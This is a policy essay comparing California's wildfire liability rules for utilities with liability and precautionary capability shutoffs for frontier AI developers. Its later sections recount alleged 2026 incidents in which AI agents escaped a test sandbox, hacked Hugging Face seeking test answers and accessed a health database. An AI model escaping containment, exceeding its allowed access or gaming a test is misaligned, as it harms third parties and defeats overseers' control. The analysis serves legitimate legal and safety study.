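# Liability for Frontier AI Developers and Precautionary Capability Shutoffs: Evidence from Utility Wildfires

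## Why utility wildfires are compared with frontier AI

Electric utilities in the western United States own power lines that sometimes start wildfires. A line usually carries current across dry country safely, but in a high wind it may break or touch a tree and start a fire that destroys a town. Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have a similar problem, because a model that handles millions of harmless requests may, under some conditions, help cause a disaster. In both industries, a few companies supply something that society depends on, or is coming to depend on, and none of them can make it fully safe.

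That leaves the questions of who should pay for the damage and when a company should shut off its power lines or AI system as a precaution. The debate over these questions is much newer for AI than for electric utilities. California's utilities, courts and regulators have argued over both since 2007, when San Diego Gas & Electric's equipment started a fire that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes.

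### How a private utility works, and how its lines start fires

A private utility is a shareholder-owned company with a legal monopoly on delivering electricity in its territory, so customers cannot switch to a competitor. In exchange, the utility must serve everyone there, including the household at the end of a long line through forest, and may charge only the rates that a state regulator approves. Three such companies cover most of California: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest, Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates all three.

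Every four years each utility forecasts its spending, and the commission decides how much of it customers will pay for through their bills. Coby Joseph's *Case study* (2023) of California's wildfire safety standards explains that utilities earn different returns on construction and operations. When a utility builds something the commission has approved, such as a new line, it recovers the cost plus a fixed profit. When it spends on operations, such as trimming trees, it recovers the forecast cost without a profit, but it keeps whatever it does not spend. A utility with $100 million approved for trimming that spends $90 million keeps the other $10 million, though it may lose that gain if a tree falls on a line.

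Most of the lines run overhead. Wind can blow a branch onto a wire, knock two wires together or snap a worn part so that a live wire drops. The resulting electric arc throws hot metal into dry grass, and the same wind spreads the fire. Reclosers, which automatically switch the current back on after a fault, can make this worse. Restoring current is useful if a branch has only brushed the wire, but dangerous if the wire is lying on the ground. PG&E's reclosers may have contributed to a 2017 fire that killed three people. In 2018, an old and poorly inspected PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85.

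It is hard to observe how often wind creates such hazards, because a damaged line does not always start a fire. After a 2019 shutoff that affected about a million PG&E customers, inspections found 550 instances of wind damage that could have ignited fires had the lines been live, according to Energy Central's *Rising Fire Risk Prompts Utilities to Deliberately Cut Power*. Most of this damage might not have started a fire even with the power on.

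Burying the lines would remove nearly all of the danger. Bloomberg Government's *Wildfire Liabilities Push Utilities to Use AI to Fight Blazes* (2025) puts the cost at more than $3 million a mile, and Joseph cites an estimate of more than $750 billion for all existing overhead lines. Insulated covers on the wires are much cheaper but somewhat less effective. Whatever mix of the two a utility chooses, it will still be running some dangerous lines for years.

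### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adopts a definition of frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as the technology advances. In training, the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Nobody writes the model's behavior line by line. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards, and either sells access over the internet or publishes the weights for anyone to run. Researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) treats this problem as a permanent condition to manage because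 he doubts that anyone will ever solve it perfectly.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers whose models pass a threshold of computing power, and those with revenue of $500 million or more must write safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarizes as incidents that injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The Camp Fire killed enough people that it would have met this definition regardless of the damage it did.

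No AI incident has yet done harm on the scale of the Camp Fire, but developers have lost control of their systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy organizations, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their supposedly protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's online platform. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI did not discover the incident until days later, and that other agents have since gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. By August, well before the lawsuit, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July break-in, according to Axios' *Making companies liable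 could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

### Fault, and switching things off

American law has two main ways of making a company pay for an accident. Under negligence, a company is liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable even if it took reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work?* illustrates strict liability with a neighbor who must pay when their dog gets through the fence and damages a car, no matter how good the fence was.

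If a power line falls in a storm and burns forty houses, the usual rule is negligence, so the owners must show that the utility did something a careful operator would not have done, such as skipping inspections. Under strict liability, they would only need to show that the line started the fire. Courts reserve strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI is one of these activities. California already makes its private utilities pay for property damage without fault, but under a different doctrine, a constitutional claim called inverse condemnation.

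Even under strict liability, someone has to establish what caused the harm. For a fire, this often means finding the broken part. Suppose a criminal uses a model to help attack a hospital's computers, but also had skill, accomplices and access to a search engine. Someone then has to decide how much the model contributed.

A power shutoff, officially a Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS), is a utility's deliberate, temporary power cut to stop its lines from starting a fire. The utility monitors the weather and the dryness of the vegetation, and cuts power to particular areas when the danger looks high enough. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Californian utilities pioneered the practice, that companies from Hawaii to Texas now sometimes use it, and that cuts may last 18 hours or several days. *Public Safety Power Shutoff*, a technical summary from EPRI, the electricity industry's research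 institute, points out that frequent shutoffs anger customers. But a utility that seldom cuts the power leaves its lines live on dangerous days.

The corresponding step for AI is a capability shutoff, a deliberate and usually temporary restriction on what a model will do or who may use it, imposed because someone judges the risk to be high. A developer might block requests on one subject, admit only vetted customers, or withdraw the model altogether. Throttling, which slows or limits use without ending it, is a partial shutoff. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that developers' own written policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards are not good enough for the risk.

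### Where the comparison comes from

In May 2023 Holden Karnofsky, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, invited people to study safety standards in other industries and report what AI could learn from them. He argued in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (Karnofsky, 2023) that standards are very hard to design from first principles, and that other industries had taken decades to discover problems, while AI might not have that long. He offered to pay for up to 50 hours by default, at $75 an hour or more, and did not require any expertise. He also warned that no other industry would be a perfect analogy. The call produced several dozen studies, and a year later he published links to those he had permission to share in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024), but had not managed to write up his own reflections on them.

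Joseph answered the call with the wildfire study, which he dated October 2023. It took about 65 hours of research, interviewing and writing. He interviewed four people: Michael Wara, a Stanford legal scholar who advises California's wildfire safety office on risk; Melissa Semcer, a former deputy director of that office; Tom Long, director of legal strategy at the advocacy group TURN; and Marc Joseph, a former law firm president and the author's father. His introduction lists eight possible similarities between the utilities and the leading AI companies:

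- A small number of companies pose the catastrophic risk.
- Nobody can eliminate the risk entirely, at least in the short to medium term.
- The risk has grown quickly.
- Its level and its sources have been highly uncertain.
- So have the cost and effectiveness of the available precautions.
- The safety standards partly resemble licensing, and approval rests on a fairly subjective judgment across many measures.
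- Safety has a price for the general public, chiefly higher electricity rates.
- The companies are well known and care about their reputations.

Joseph's study is useful, but it is thin support for a theory. Two of the four interviewees had worked for or advised the safety office whose performance he was assessing, and he says this may have biased them. None of the interviewees he names spoke for a utility. He often credits a finding to "one expert", so readers cannot tell which of the four held the view or whether the others agreed. The study also predates the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and the legislation that followed. Most importantly, it is a study of utilities, and Joseph offers the similarities to AI only as possibilities. He says that some may turn into dissimilarities, and adds in a footnote that even the small number of companies may not remain a parallel.

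Some of these similarities have held up better than others. The risks and the precautions are at least as uncertain for frontier AI as they ever were for power lines. Licensing fits poorly so far, because SB 53 requires developers to write a safety framework and report incidents but not to get the state's approval. The November 2026 complaint names five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX), a small number like California's three utilities. But Ball estimates that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, and available to a wider range of people, so many more companies may be able to do a given kind of damage than are at the frontier.

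Joseph lists no-fault liability among the strategies that may be relevant to AI because he found that it changed utilities' behavior more than fines did, though not always enough. He discusses power shutoffs only as a way to prevent fires, so treating them as a model for restricting AI is an inference from the utility record.

### Later authors

Few others have taken up the comparison. Ball, a policy researcher, comes closest. He proposes a safe harbor for AI developers, meaning protection from some lawsuits if they meet private safety standards, and uses power lines to show where liability should end. An electricity company can be liable, often strictly, when a badly maintained line fails and causes a fire, but he argues that it would be "incoherent" to sue the company because a customer misused electricity. Similarly, he argues that few would dispute a developer's liability if a model under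 test got out of its secure environment and began defrauding people. He thinks the safe harbor should apply when a customer uses a model to commit fraud.

Ball published that example in April 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's agents got loose. The wildfire record seems to bear most directly on cases where the company's own system does the damage. Ball's treatment of misuse is less convincing. A power company cannot tell whether its electricity is running a kettle or a counterfeiter's press, and it has no way to cut off only the press. A developer that sells access to its model can monitor for illicit requests, which is a reason to expect more of it than of a power company. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards that a frontier developer should provide.

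Three other works draw different lessons from the energy industry, and none of them is about fires. Christopher Covino, in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, recommends the arrangement that Congress set up after the 2003 blackouts, in which an industry body writes reliability standards for the grid and a federal commission oversees that body. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes public AI utilities to share out access. Nuclear power is the closer alternative to wildfires as a model for disaster liability, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes it as the precedent for making frontier developers strictly liable up to a limit.

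### Where the two industries differ

AI developers compete for customers, whereas a utility that cuts the power keeps its customers because they have no other supplier. If a developer restricts its model, it may lose customers to a rival within days. If the rival's model can do the same dangerous thing, the restriction costs the developer money and does little to improve safety.

AI developers also have no guaranteed income. A utility can ask its regulator to let it recover the cost of precautions, and sometimes of fires, from customers who must keep paying. A developer has only its sales and its investors. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* notes that most major AI companies are not yet profitable, and Schneier and Sanders (2026) plan for the possibility of failure in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize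 Them*. A liability bill that a utility could spread over decades of electricity rates might put a developer out of business.

A utility has a duty to serve everyone in its territory and must justify a shutoff to its regulator. A developer generally owes service only to those it has contracted with, on terms it largely wrote. Restricting a model should therefore be legally easier than blacking out a county, although the practical difference will shrink as hospitals, banks and governments build their work around AI. A developer may also be able to switch users to a weaker, safer model, whereas a utility has no safer form of electricity to send down the same line. *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI* proposes that regulators require providers to keep such models ready for an emergency, much as hospitals keep backup power.

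A wildfire also burns in one place, under one state's law, and the utility can cut power to the line that might start it. AI developers sell worldwide, and their models may cause harm in countries where they have no office. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies, and anyone with a copy can often remove the safeguards at little cost.

The most fundamental difference may be that people who want to misuse a model adapt to its developer's precautions, while wind does not respond to a utility's. A utility can therefore learn from past storms and use a forecast to choose the day and district for a shutoff. A developer faces people who look for whatever it failed to block and try again after each fix, so months without an incident are weaker evidence of safety from misuse than from the weather.

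## How California makes utilities pay for fires without fault

The rule that California utilities must pay even for fires they took reasonable care to prevent comes from judges, not from a statute. The judges derived it from a clause in the state constitution about the government taking people's land, mainly in lawsuits against Southern California Edison.

### One fire, from ignition to payment

At about 6:37 a.m. on October 27, 1993, a strong wind broke one of Edison's lines in San Bernardino County. According to Justice Ramirez's opinion in *Barham v. Southern Cal. Edison Co* (1999), the broken 12,000-volt line touched a 33,000-volt line above it, sending a surge three-quarters of a mile to a pole whose lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from high voltage, could not withstand it. Superheated parts fell into brush near the foot of the pole and started the Mill Creek Fire.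 An Edison contractor had done its yearly clearing around the pole that March, but some plants had grown back.

Virgil and Alice Barham sued Edison for the damage to their property. So did the telephone company GTE and the state forestry department, which had led the fight against the fire. The jury found Edison negligent, and the judgments came to $400,500 for the Barhams, $295,637 for the department and $193,804 for GTE. But the trial judge rejected the Barhams' further claim for inverse condemnation. They appealed despite winning on negligence, because the rejected claim would add other damages and interest for the years before the judgment.

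A government that wants land for a road can condemn it, which means forcing the owner to give it up for fair compensation. In inverse condemnation, the government has already taken or damaged the property without paying, and the owner sues for the money. California's first constitution, of 1849, required compensation only if the government physically invaded the property. *Burning Down the House* (Jacoby 2022), a law student's case against the present rule, explains that a revision in 1879 added the words "or damaged", which the federal constitution lacks. The clause, now Article I, section 19, is especially valuable to owners whose property a public body has damaged, because California law otherwise protects public bodies from many lawsuits.

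To win, an owner has to prove that a public entity took or damaged the property for a public use. Under a 1965 state supreme court decision, the owner does not have to show that the damage was foreseeable or that anyone was careless. This removes much of what lawyers dispute after a fire. At the Mill Creek trial, expert witnesses disagreed over whether the hot parts had landed inside the ten-foot circle that Edison's contractor was supposed to clear. That matters for whether Edison was careless, but under inverse condemnation Edison would owe the Barhams for their property either way.

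Inverse condemnation covers only property, though that can include the contents of a house as well as the building. A family that loses someone in a fire must rely on negligence or another ordinary claim for the death. Plaintiffs who prove negligence can also recover for environmental damage, the cost of replanting forests and lost profits, according to *Wildfire Liability in California*, a Legal Planet primer by the Berkeley legal scholar Dan Farber. An insurer that has paid a homeowner has a right, called subrogation, to recover the payment from whoever caused the loss. The law firm Cozen O'Connor cites California decisions that let insurers do so through inverse condemnation.

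### Why courts treat a private company as a public body

Edison argued on appeal that it could not be liable as a public entity because it was a private company. The three judges disagreed. The state supreme court had held in 1979, in a case about discrimination by a telephone company, that a public utility is in many ways more like a government body than a private employer. Courts had also made publicly owned utilities pay for almost identical fires. The judges saw no rational basis for treating homeowners differently depending on whether shareholders or a city owned the power line.

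A California court found that a power circuit served a public use because it supplied more than 1,000 households. In a 1987 case, PG&E was not liable in inverse condemnation for a landslide because the trench that contributed to it served a private use. PG&E had dug the trench to bring gas and electricity to 16 lots under a contract with the subdivision's builder.

The Barhams' victory was based on a view about fairness. Everyone on the circuit benefits from the line, but when it fails, a few people suffer most of the damage. Ramirez held that the community that benefits should share the loss.

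Edison challenged the rule again after a large bird touched both a live wire and grounded equipment on a pole in Newhall in 2006. The current burned Pacific Bell's underground telephone cables. Edison had installed guards to keep animals away from the wires, and Pacific Bell knew about the risk and had put its cables in Edison's trench, which reduced costs. Pacific Bell still won, after apparently dropping its negligence claim. The judgment was $123,842, made up of $74,767 for the damage plus interest, attorney fees and costs. Nobody had to show that Edison did anything wrong, which makes this a much clearer example of liability without fault than the Mill Creek Fire.

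Justice Chaney (2012), in *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. Southern California Edison Co*, put more weight than Ramirez had on Edison's monopoly. The government could have supplied electricity itself but chose to grant Edison a franchise, and in Chaney's view this delegation did not change who should bear the losses. Chaney also refused Edison's request to consider whether it had acted reasonably, as California courts do with levees and other flood works. Floods threaten land even without a levee, and strict liability might discourage people from building one, but Pacific Bell's cables were in no danger from ground faults until Edison put its equipment there.

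### A tighter test of cause

A 2019 state supreme court decision about a sewage backup made inverse condemnation harder to prove. A blockage in a sewer main in Oroville, probably caused by tree roots, had sent sewage up through the sinks and toilets of a dental practice. The building lacked a valve, required by the city's plumbing code, that would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. Lower courts had held the city liable because its blocked sewer was one of the causes.

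In *City of Oroville v. Superior Court*, Justice Cuéllar (2019) reversed that result. For a public body to be liable, the damage must be substantially due to a risk inherent in the way it deliberately designed, built or maintained its works, and courts may consider what it failed to do. He expressly refused to make public bodies liable for every loss with some connection to their projects.

The test still does not require fault. A city might reasonably choose a cheaper design because damage is unlikely and better protection is expensive. If the damage happens anyway, the city must pay, because it was in a better position than its neighbors to judge the risk. The same is true of a city that saves money by skipping inspections and making repairs only after something breaks.

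Edison tried to use the new test after the Thomas Fire, which started in two places on December 4, 2017 and burned more than 281,000 acres. An avocado farm, one of many plaintiffs, sued by checking boxes on a standard form linked to a shared complaint. That complaint alleged that Edison had missed its targets for inspecting old poles and had changed its software so that the share needing repair fell from 22 percent to 9 percent. Edison replied that if its carelessness had caused the fire, the fire was not an unavoidable consequence of its power lines.

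In *Simple Avo Paradise Ranch, LLC v. Southern California Edison Company* (2024), Edison offered its own alleged negligence as a defense. The California Court of Appeal rejected the argument because a public entity owes compensation whether it acted deliberately or negligently. The court upheld a $1.75 million judgment for the farm, which the two sides had agreed on so that Edison could appeal. The farm had not proved its allegations at trial, and the court decided only that they were sufficient to support the claim.

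### Who ends up with the bill

In that appeal, Edison mainly argued that a city can raise taxes to pay a judgment, but a private utility needs the state commission's permission to charge its customers more. If the commission refuses, shareholders bear the loss instead of the people who benefit from the lines. Chaney had dismissed this worry in 2012 because Edison had no evidence that the commission would refuse. Five years later, the commission refused such a request from San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E).

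SDG&E had spent $2.4 billion on claims and legal fees from three fires in October 2007. Insurance covered $1.1 billion of this, and a cable company and three contractors paid $824 million. SDG&E asked to collect $379 million of the rest from its customers, which would have cost a typical household $1.67 a month for six years. The commission then held a prudence review, in which a utility must prove it used reasonable judgment given what it knew or should have known at the time.

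SDG&E failed on all three fires, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Denying Application* (2017) records:

- Before the Witch Fire, a backcountry line had three faults in three and a half hours, during an official warning of dangerous fire weather. In the previous 24 years, the line had had only nine days with more than one fault. SDG&E did not shut it off until 6.5 hours after the first fault, when the fire was already burning.
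- Before the Guejito Fire, three inspections had failed to find that a power line was only 3.3 feet from a cable company's wire, although the rules required six feet.
- The Rice Fire began when a limb fell from a fast-growing sycamore. An inspector had marked the tree for trimming in July, but nobody had trimmed it by late October.

SDG&E objected that it owed the money regardless of how careful it had been, but could recover it from customers only if it had been prudent. In its *Order Denying Rehearing of Decision (D.) 17-11-033* (2018), the California Public Utilities Commission replied that a statute allows it to approve only reasonable charges, and that it had no power to set the statute aside. SDG&E had also settled its lawsuits, so no court had found it strictly liable. The California Court of Appeal, in *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018), upheld the Commission's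 refusal and noted that SDG&E could have passed on the cost if it had been prudent.

SDG&E then asked the US Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019), whether a state may impose this liability without ensuring that customers share it. The company argued that imposing it that way was a taking of property without compensation. The court declined to hear the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rejects SDG&E appeal on who pays for wildfire costs* (2019).

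California therefore considers whether the utility was careful only after property owners have a right to payment, in order to decide whether customers or shareholders bear the cost. For shareholders, this resembles a negligence rule but is harsher in two ways. The utility has to prove that it was careful, while a negligence rule would put the burden of proof on the plaintiff. The commission also does not have to find that better management would have prevented the fire. SDG&E argued that sending an engineer to locate the faults before the Witch Fire would have taken too long to help, and the commission rejected this as irrelevant.

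The burden of proof may have mattered a great deal. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission rates, presumes that a utility's costs are prudent unless someone challenges them. It found that SDG&E had maintained its lines prudently before the same fires, and the company recovered $80 million through federal rates.

The Court of Appeal took up the rates objection again in the Thomas Fire case. It said neither Ramirez nor Chaney had assumed Edison could raise rates whenever it liked. Even a city-owned utility would remain liable if the legislature put its rates under the commission's control, because the rule exists to keep individual owners from bearing more than their share. The court added that the decision against SDG&E did not prove Edison would lose its own request.

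This is a good answer for the owners, who need compensation whatever the commission does later. It is less satisfactory for a utility that was careful but cannot prove it, because its shareholders would bear a loss that, by the courts' own reasoning, everyone who uses the lines should share.

### The rule in other western states

Property owners can sue a utility for negligence in every western state, but according to Legal Planet's primer, California is apparently the only one that also allows inverse condemnation claims against private utilities. The others either reject such claims or have not clearly decided. The Barhams could have won their negligence claim in any of these states if a jury had seen the evidence the same way. Pacific Bell would probably have lost under a negligence rule, because Edison had installed guards against that kind of accident. California's rule therefore makes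 the most difference when a utility was careful, or when nobody can prove it was careless.

Jacoby prefers a negligence rule. She argues that strict liability raises electricity rates for everyone, including people who live far from danger, to cover losses in fire-prone areas. The state has begun to consider a change. The California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) lists abolishing inverse condemnation for utility fires as one option.

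### Would the doctrine fit AI developers?

None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to a frontier developer means inferring what the judges' reasons would imply. The most obvious obstacle is that no government has given frontier developers their market or keeps others out of it. Chaney distinguished Edison from private parties that had defeated similar claims by pointing to its state-protected monopoly franchise. If a government licensed a few developers and excluded everyone else, they would be much more like Edison.

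Developers also cannot take land, so one that wants a site for a data center has to find a willing seller. California allows electric companies to condemn whatever property they need for their lines, and Ramirez cited this power in concluding that transmitting electricity is a public use.

Without that power, it is uncertain whether a model serves a public use. A model open to any subscriber seems closer to a circuit serving 1,000 households than to a trench serving 16 lots. But PG&E escaped liability partly because it had dug the trench under a private contract, and developers generally provide their models under contracts too. Being useful and profitable is not enough, even for a utility. In *Patel v. Southern California Water Company*, Justice Sills (2002) held that a water company had not put land to a public use by letting two cell phone companies use its easement, a limited right to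 use someone else's land. The strongest case for public use would be a model that runs a public service, such as dispatching ambulances, though the victims might then sue the government agency instead.

Unlike a utility, a developer can raise prices without anyone's permission, so the objection that Edison and SDG&E pressed for years would not apply. But a developer's customers can leave, which a utility's cannot, so raising prices to pay for a past disaster might drive away the people who were supposed to share the cost. Developers could spread the cost more easily if they all expected similar liability and included it in their prices beforehand.

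Of these arguments, fairness applies best to AI developers. Patients whose records an AI agent steals from a government database have not agreed to the developer's terms and had no chance to negotiate a lower price or better security in exchange for the risk. The case for compensating them may be stronger than it is for many wildfire victims, who at least get electricity from the utility. Someone harmed by a model may live in a country where hardly anyone uses it.

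Cuéllar's test of cause could also be useful for AI, whatever the legal basis of the claim. A developer that saves money on monitoring, knowing some dangerous behavior will get through, resembles a city that waits for its sewers to break. A hospital that ignores a legally required security update resembles the dentists without a valve. An agent's escape from its test environment seems to be an inherent risk of how its developer built and contained it. A crime by a determined user is much harder to call an unavoidable consequence of the model's design.

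Chaney's distinction between levees and power lines may also help. If a bank uses a model to detect intruders and the model misses one, it has failed, like a levee, to stop a danger that existed without it. There is less reason to hold the developer strictly liable for that than if the model had broken into the bank.

Even if a court accepted all of this, inverse condemnation would leave out much of the harm that people fear from AI. It covers only property, so it would not compensate for deaths in an epidemic started with a model's help. Claims for losses without property damage, such as business lost during a cyberattack, would be doubtful.

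Inverse condemnation is a poor basis for making AI developers strictly liable. Fairness to bystanders supports such liability, and the power to set prices gives it some support, but developers lack the franchise and the power to take land that helped courts treat a private utility as a public body. Strict liability for AI would need another basis, either existing tort law on dangerous activities or a new statute. A legislature could adopt the principle that those who benefit should share the losses without treating a developer as part of the government. It would still have to decide whether a careful developer should pay as much as a careless one, since AI has no equivalent of the prudence review, which divides a utility's costs between customers and shareholders.

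## What AI developers can be made to pay for

Someone harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer under tort law, the rules under which injured people claim compensation. Tort law applies to every business that no statute exempts. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not they have a contract. This matters most for people who never used the model because, unlike most customers, they have not accepted terms that limit what the developer owes them.

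It is much less clear whether the stranger would win. Tort law is mostly state law that judges develop case by case, and they have decided very little about general-purpose models. A victim would probably plead negligence, product liability and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities together, hoping that one succeeds. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 is a useful test of all three because there was no criminal user to share the blame.

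### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, data or applications.

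California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with a computer on the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

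He relies heavily on foreseeability. He alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It has since told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua.

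OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

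Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly, give up the resulting profits and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about pelvic mesh.

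The nuisance claim could also be expensive, because a court can make the defendant pay to remove the danger. Three paint companies settled a California nuisance case for $305 million in 2019, after an appeals court held them responsible for cleaning up lead paint in houses built before 1951. That paint was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. Bonta therefore has to show a continuing danger, which is one reason the other losses of control matter to his case.

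Neither this money nor two other lawsuits would compensate Hugging Face for its losses. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law, but it seeks only an injunction, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI called that lawsuit "completely without merit". The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs also seek only an injunction, against five developers. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

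### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Carelessness might be the easiest thing to make a developer pay for. Two years before the break-in, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a developer whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that existing law would make the developer pay. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI broke its own safety policies and missed warnings for weeks, Hugging Face could use the same facts against OpenAI. Pusateri's point about other labs might help OpenAI argue that it did no worse than its competitors. Courts take industry practice seriously, but a jury may still decide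 that the whole industry is careless.

Getting the evidence could be harder. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that, according to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Private plaintiffs can also demand documents during a lawsuit, but few have a state's resources to fight over them.

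Causation is unusually simple here because OpenAI was running its own agents in its own tests. In many other cases, a user commits a crime and the victim has to connect it to the developer. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that a ChatGPT user stalked her while the chatbot fed his delusions, and she blames OpenAI for his conduct. He later faced four felony charges over bomb threats and an armed assault, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The family of someone killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, according to the National Law Review.

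A court in such a case will usually ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. If it could not, the user's crime breaks the chain of causation and the developer owes nothing. Developers have publicly predicted many kinds of misuse, so they will find it hard to claim surprise. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is flexible, and that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. Victims of the same kind of crime could therefore win in one state and lose in another. Some victims will never sue because they won't learn that AI was involved, as may happen when a thief uses it to steal someone's bank password.

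Doe's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) also includes a narrower claim, negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to an obviously drunk friend. This claim doesn't depend on whether a developer must guard against criminals in general, but the plaintiff has to show that the developer knew or should have known that this particular user was dangerous.

Hugging Face's biggest difficulty in a negligence claim would be that it lost money without suffering injury or property damage. Courts are much less willing to compensate for that kind of loss. For example, a gas utility's storage field near Los Angeles leaked for months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost their customers. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged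 their property.

If Hugging Face mainly paid for investigators, security repairs and staff time, it would face the same objection. It could argue that altering or copying data damages property, but that claim is much less certain than one for a burned house. The computer-access law that the nonprofit is using would help more here, since it lets an owner recover the cost of checking a system after an intrusion. But it applies to people who knowingly enter without permission, and OpenAI could reply that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

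### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. In California and most other states, a bystander can sue as well as the buyer. The plaintiff has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective when the manufacturer supplied it, and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be a manufacturing flaw in that particular item, a flaw in the design, or a missing warning.

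The term lawyers often use for this, strict liability, is misleading when applied to designs. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball corrects his earlier essay on this point. Since 1998, an influential guide for American judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. California is tougher on manufacturers. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, much as a utility must justify its conduct in a prudence review.

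Whether an AI model is legally a product is still unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts had usually not treated software as a product unless it was built into a physical object. That has begun to change. Ball mentions a ruling that let accident victims sue Snap over an app feature that displayed the user's speed. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a boy's suicide.

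Plaintiffs now make such claims routinely. Florida did so in June 2026, along with claims for negligence and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also called OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and asked the court to hold Altman, its chief executive, personally liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states and five sets of private plaintiffs sued the company in a single week that October. But these are mostly complaints, which show only that lawyers thought the theory worth trying. In late 2025, the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) still described the product theories against OpenAI as untested.

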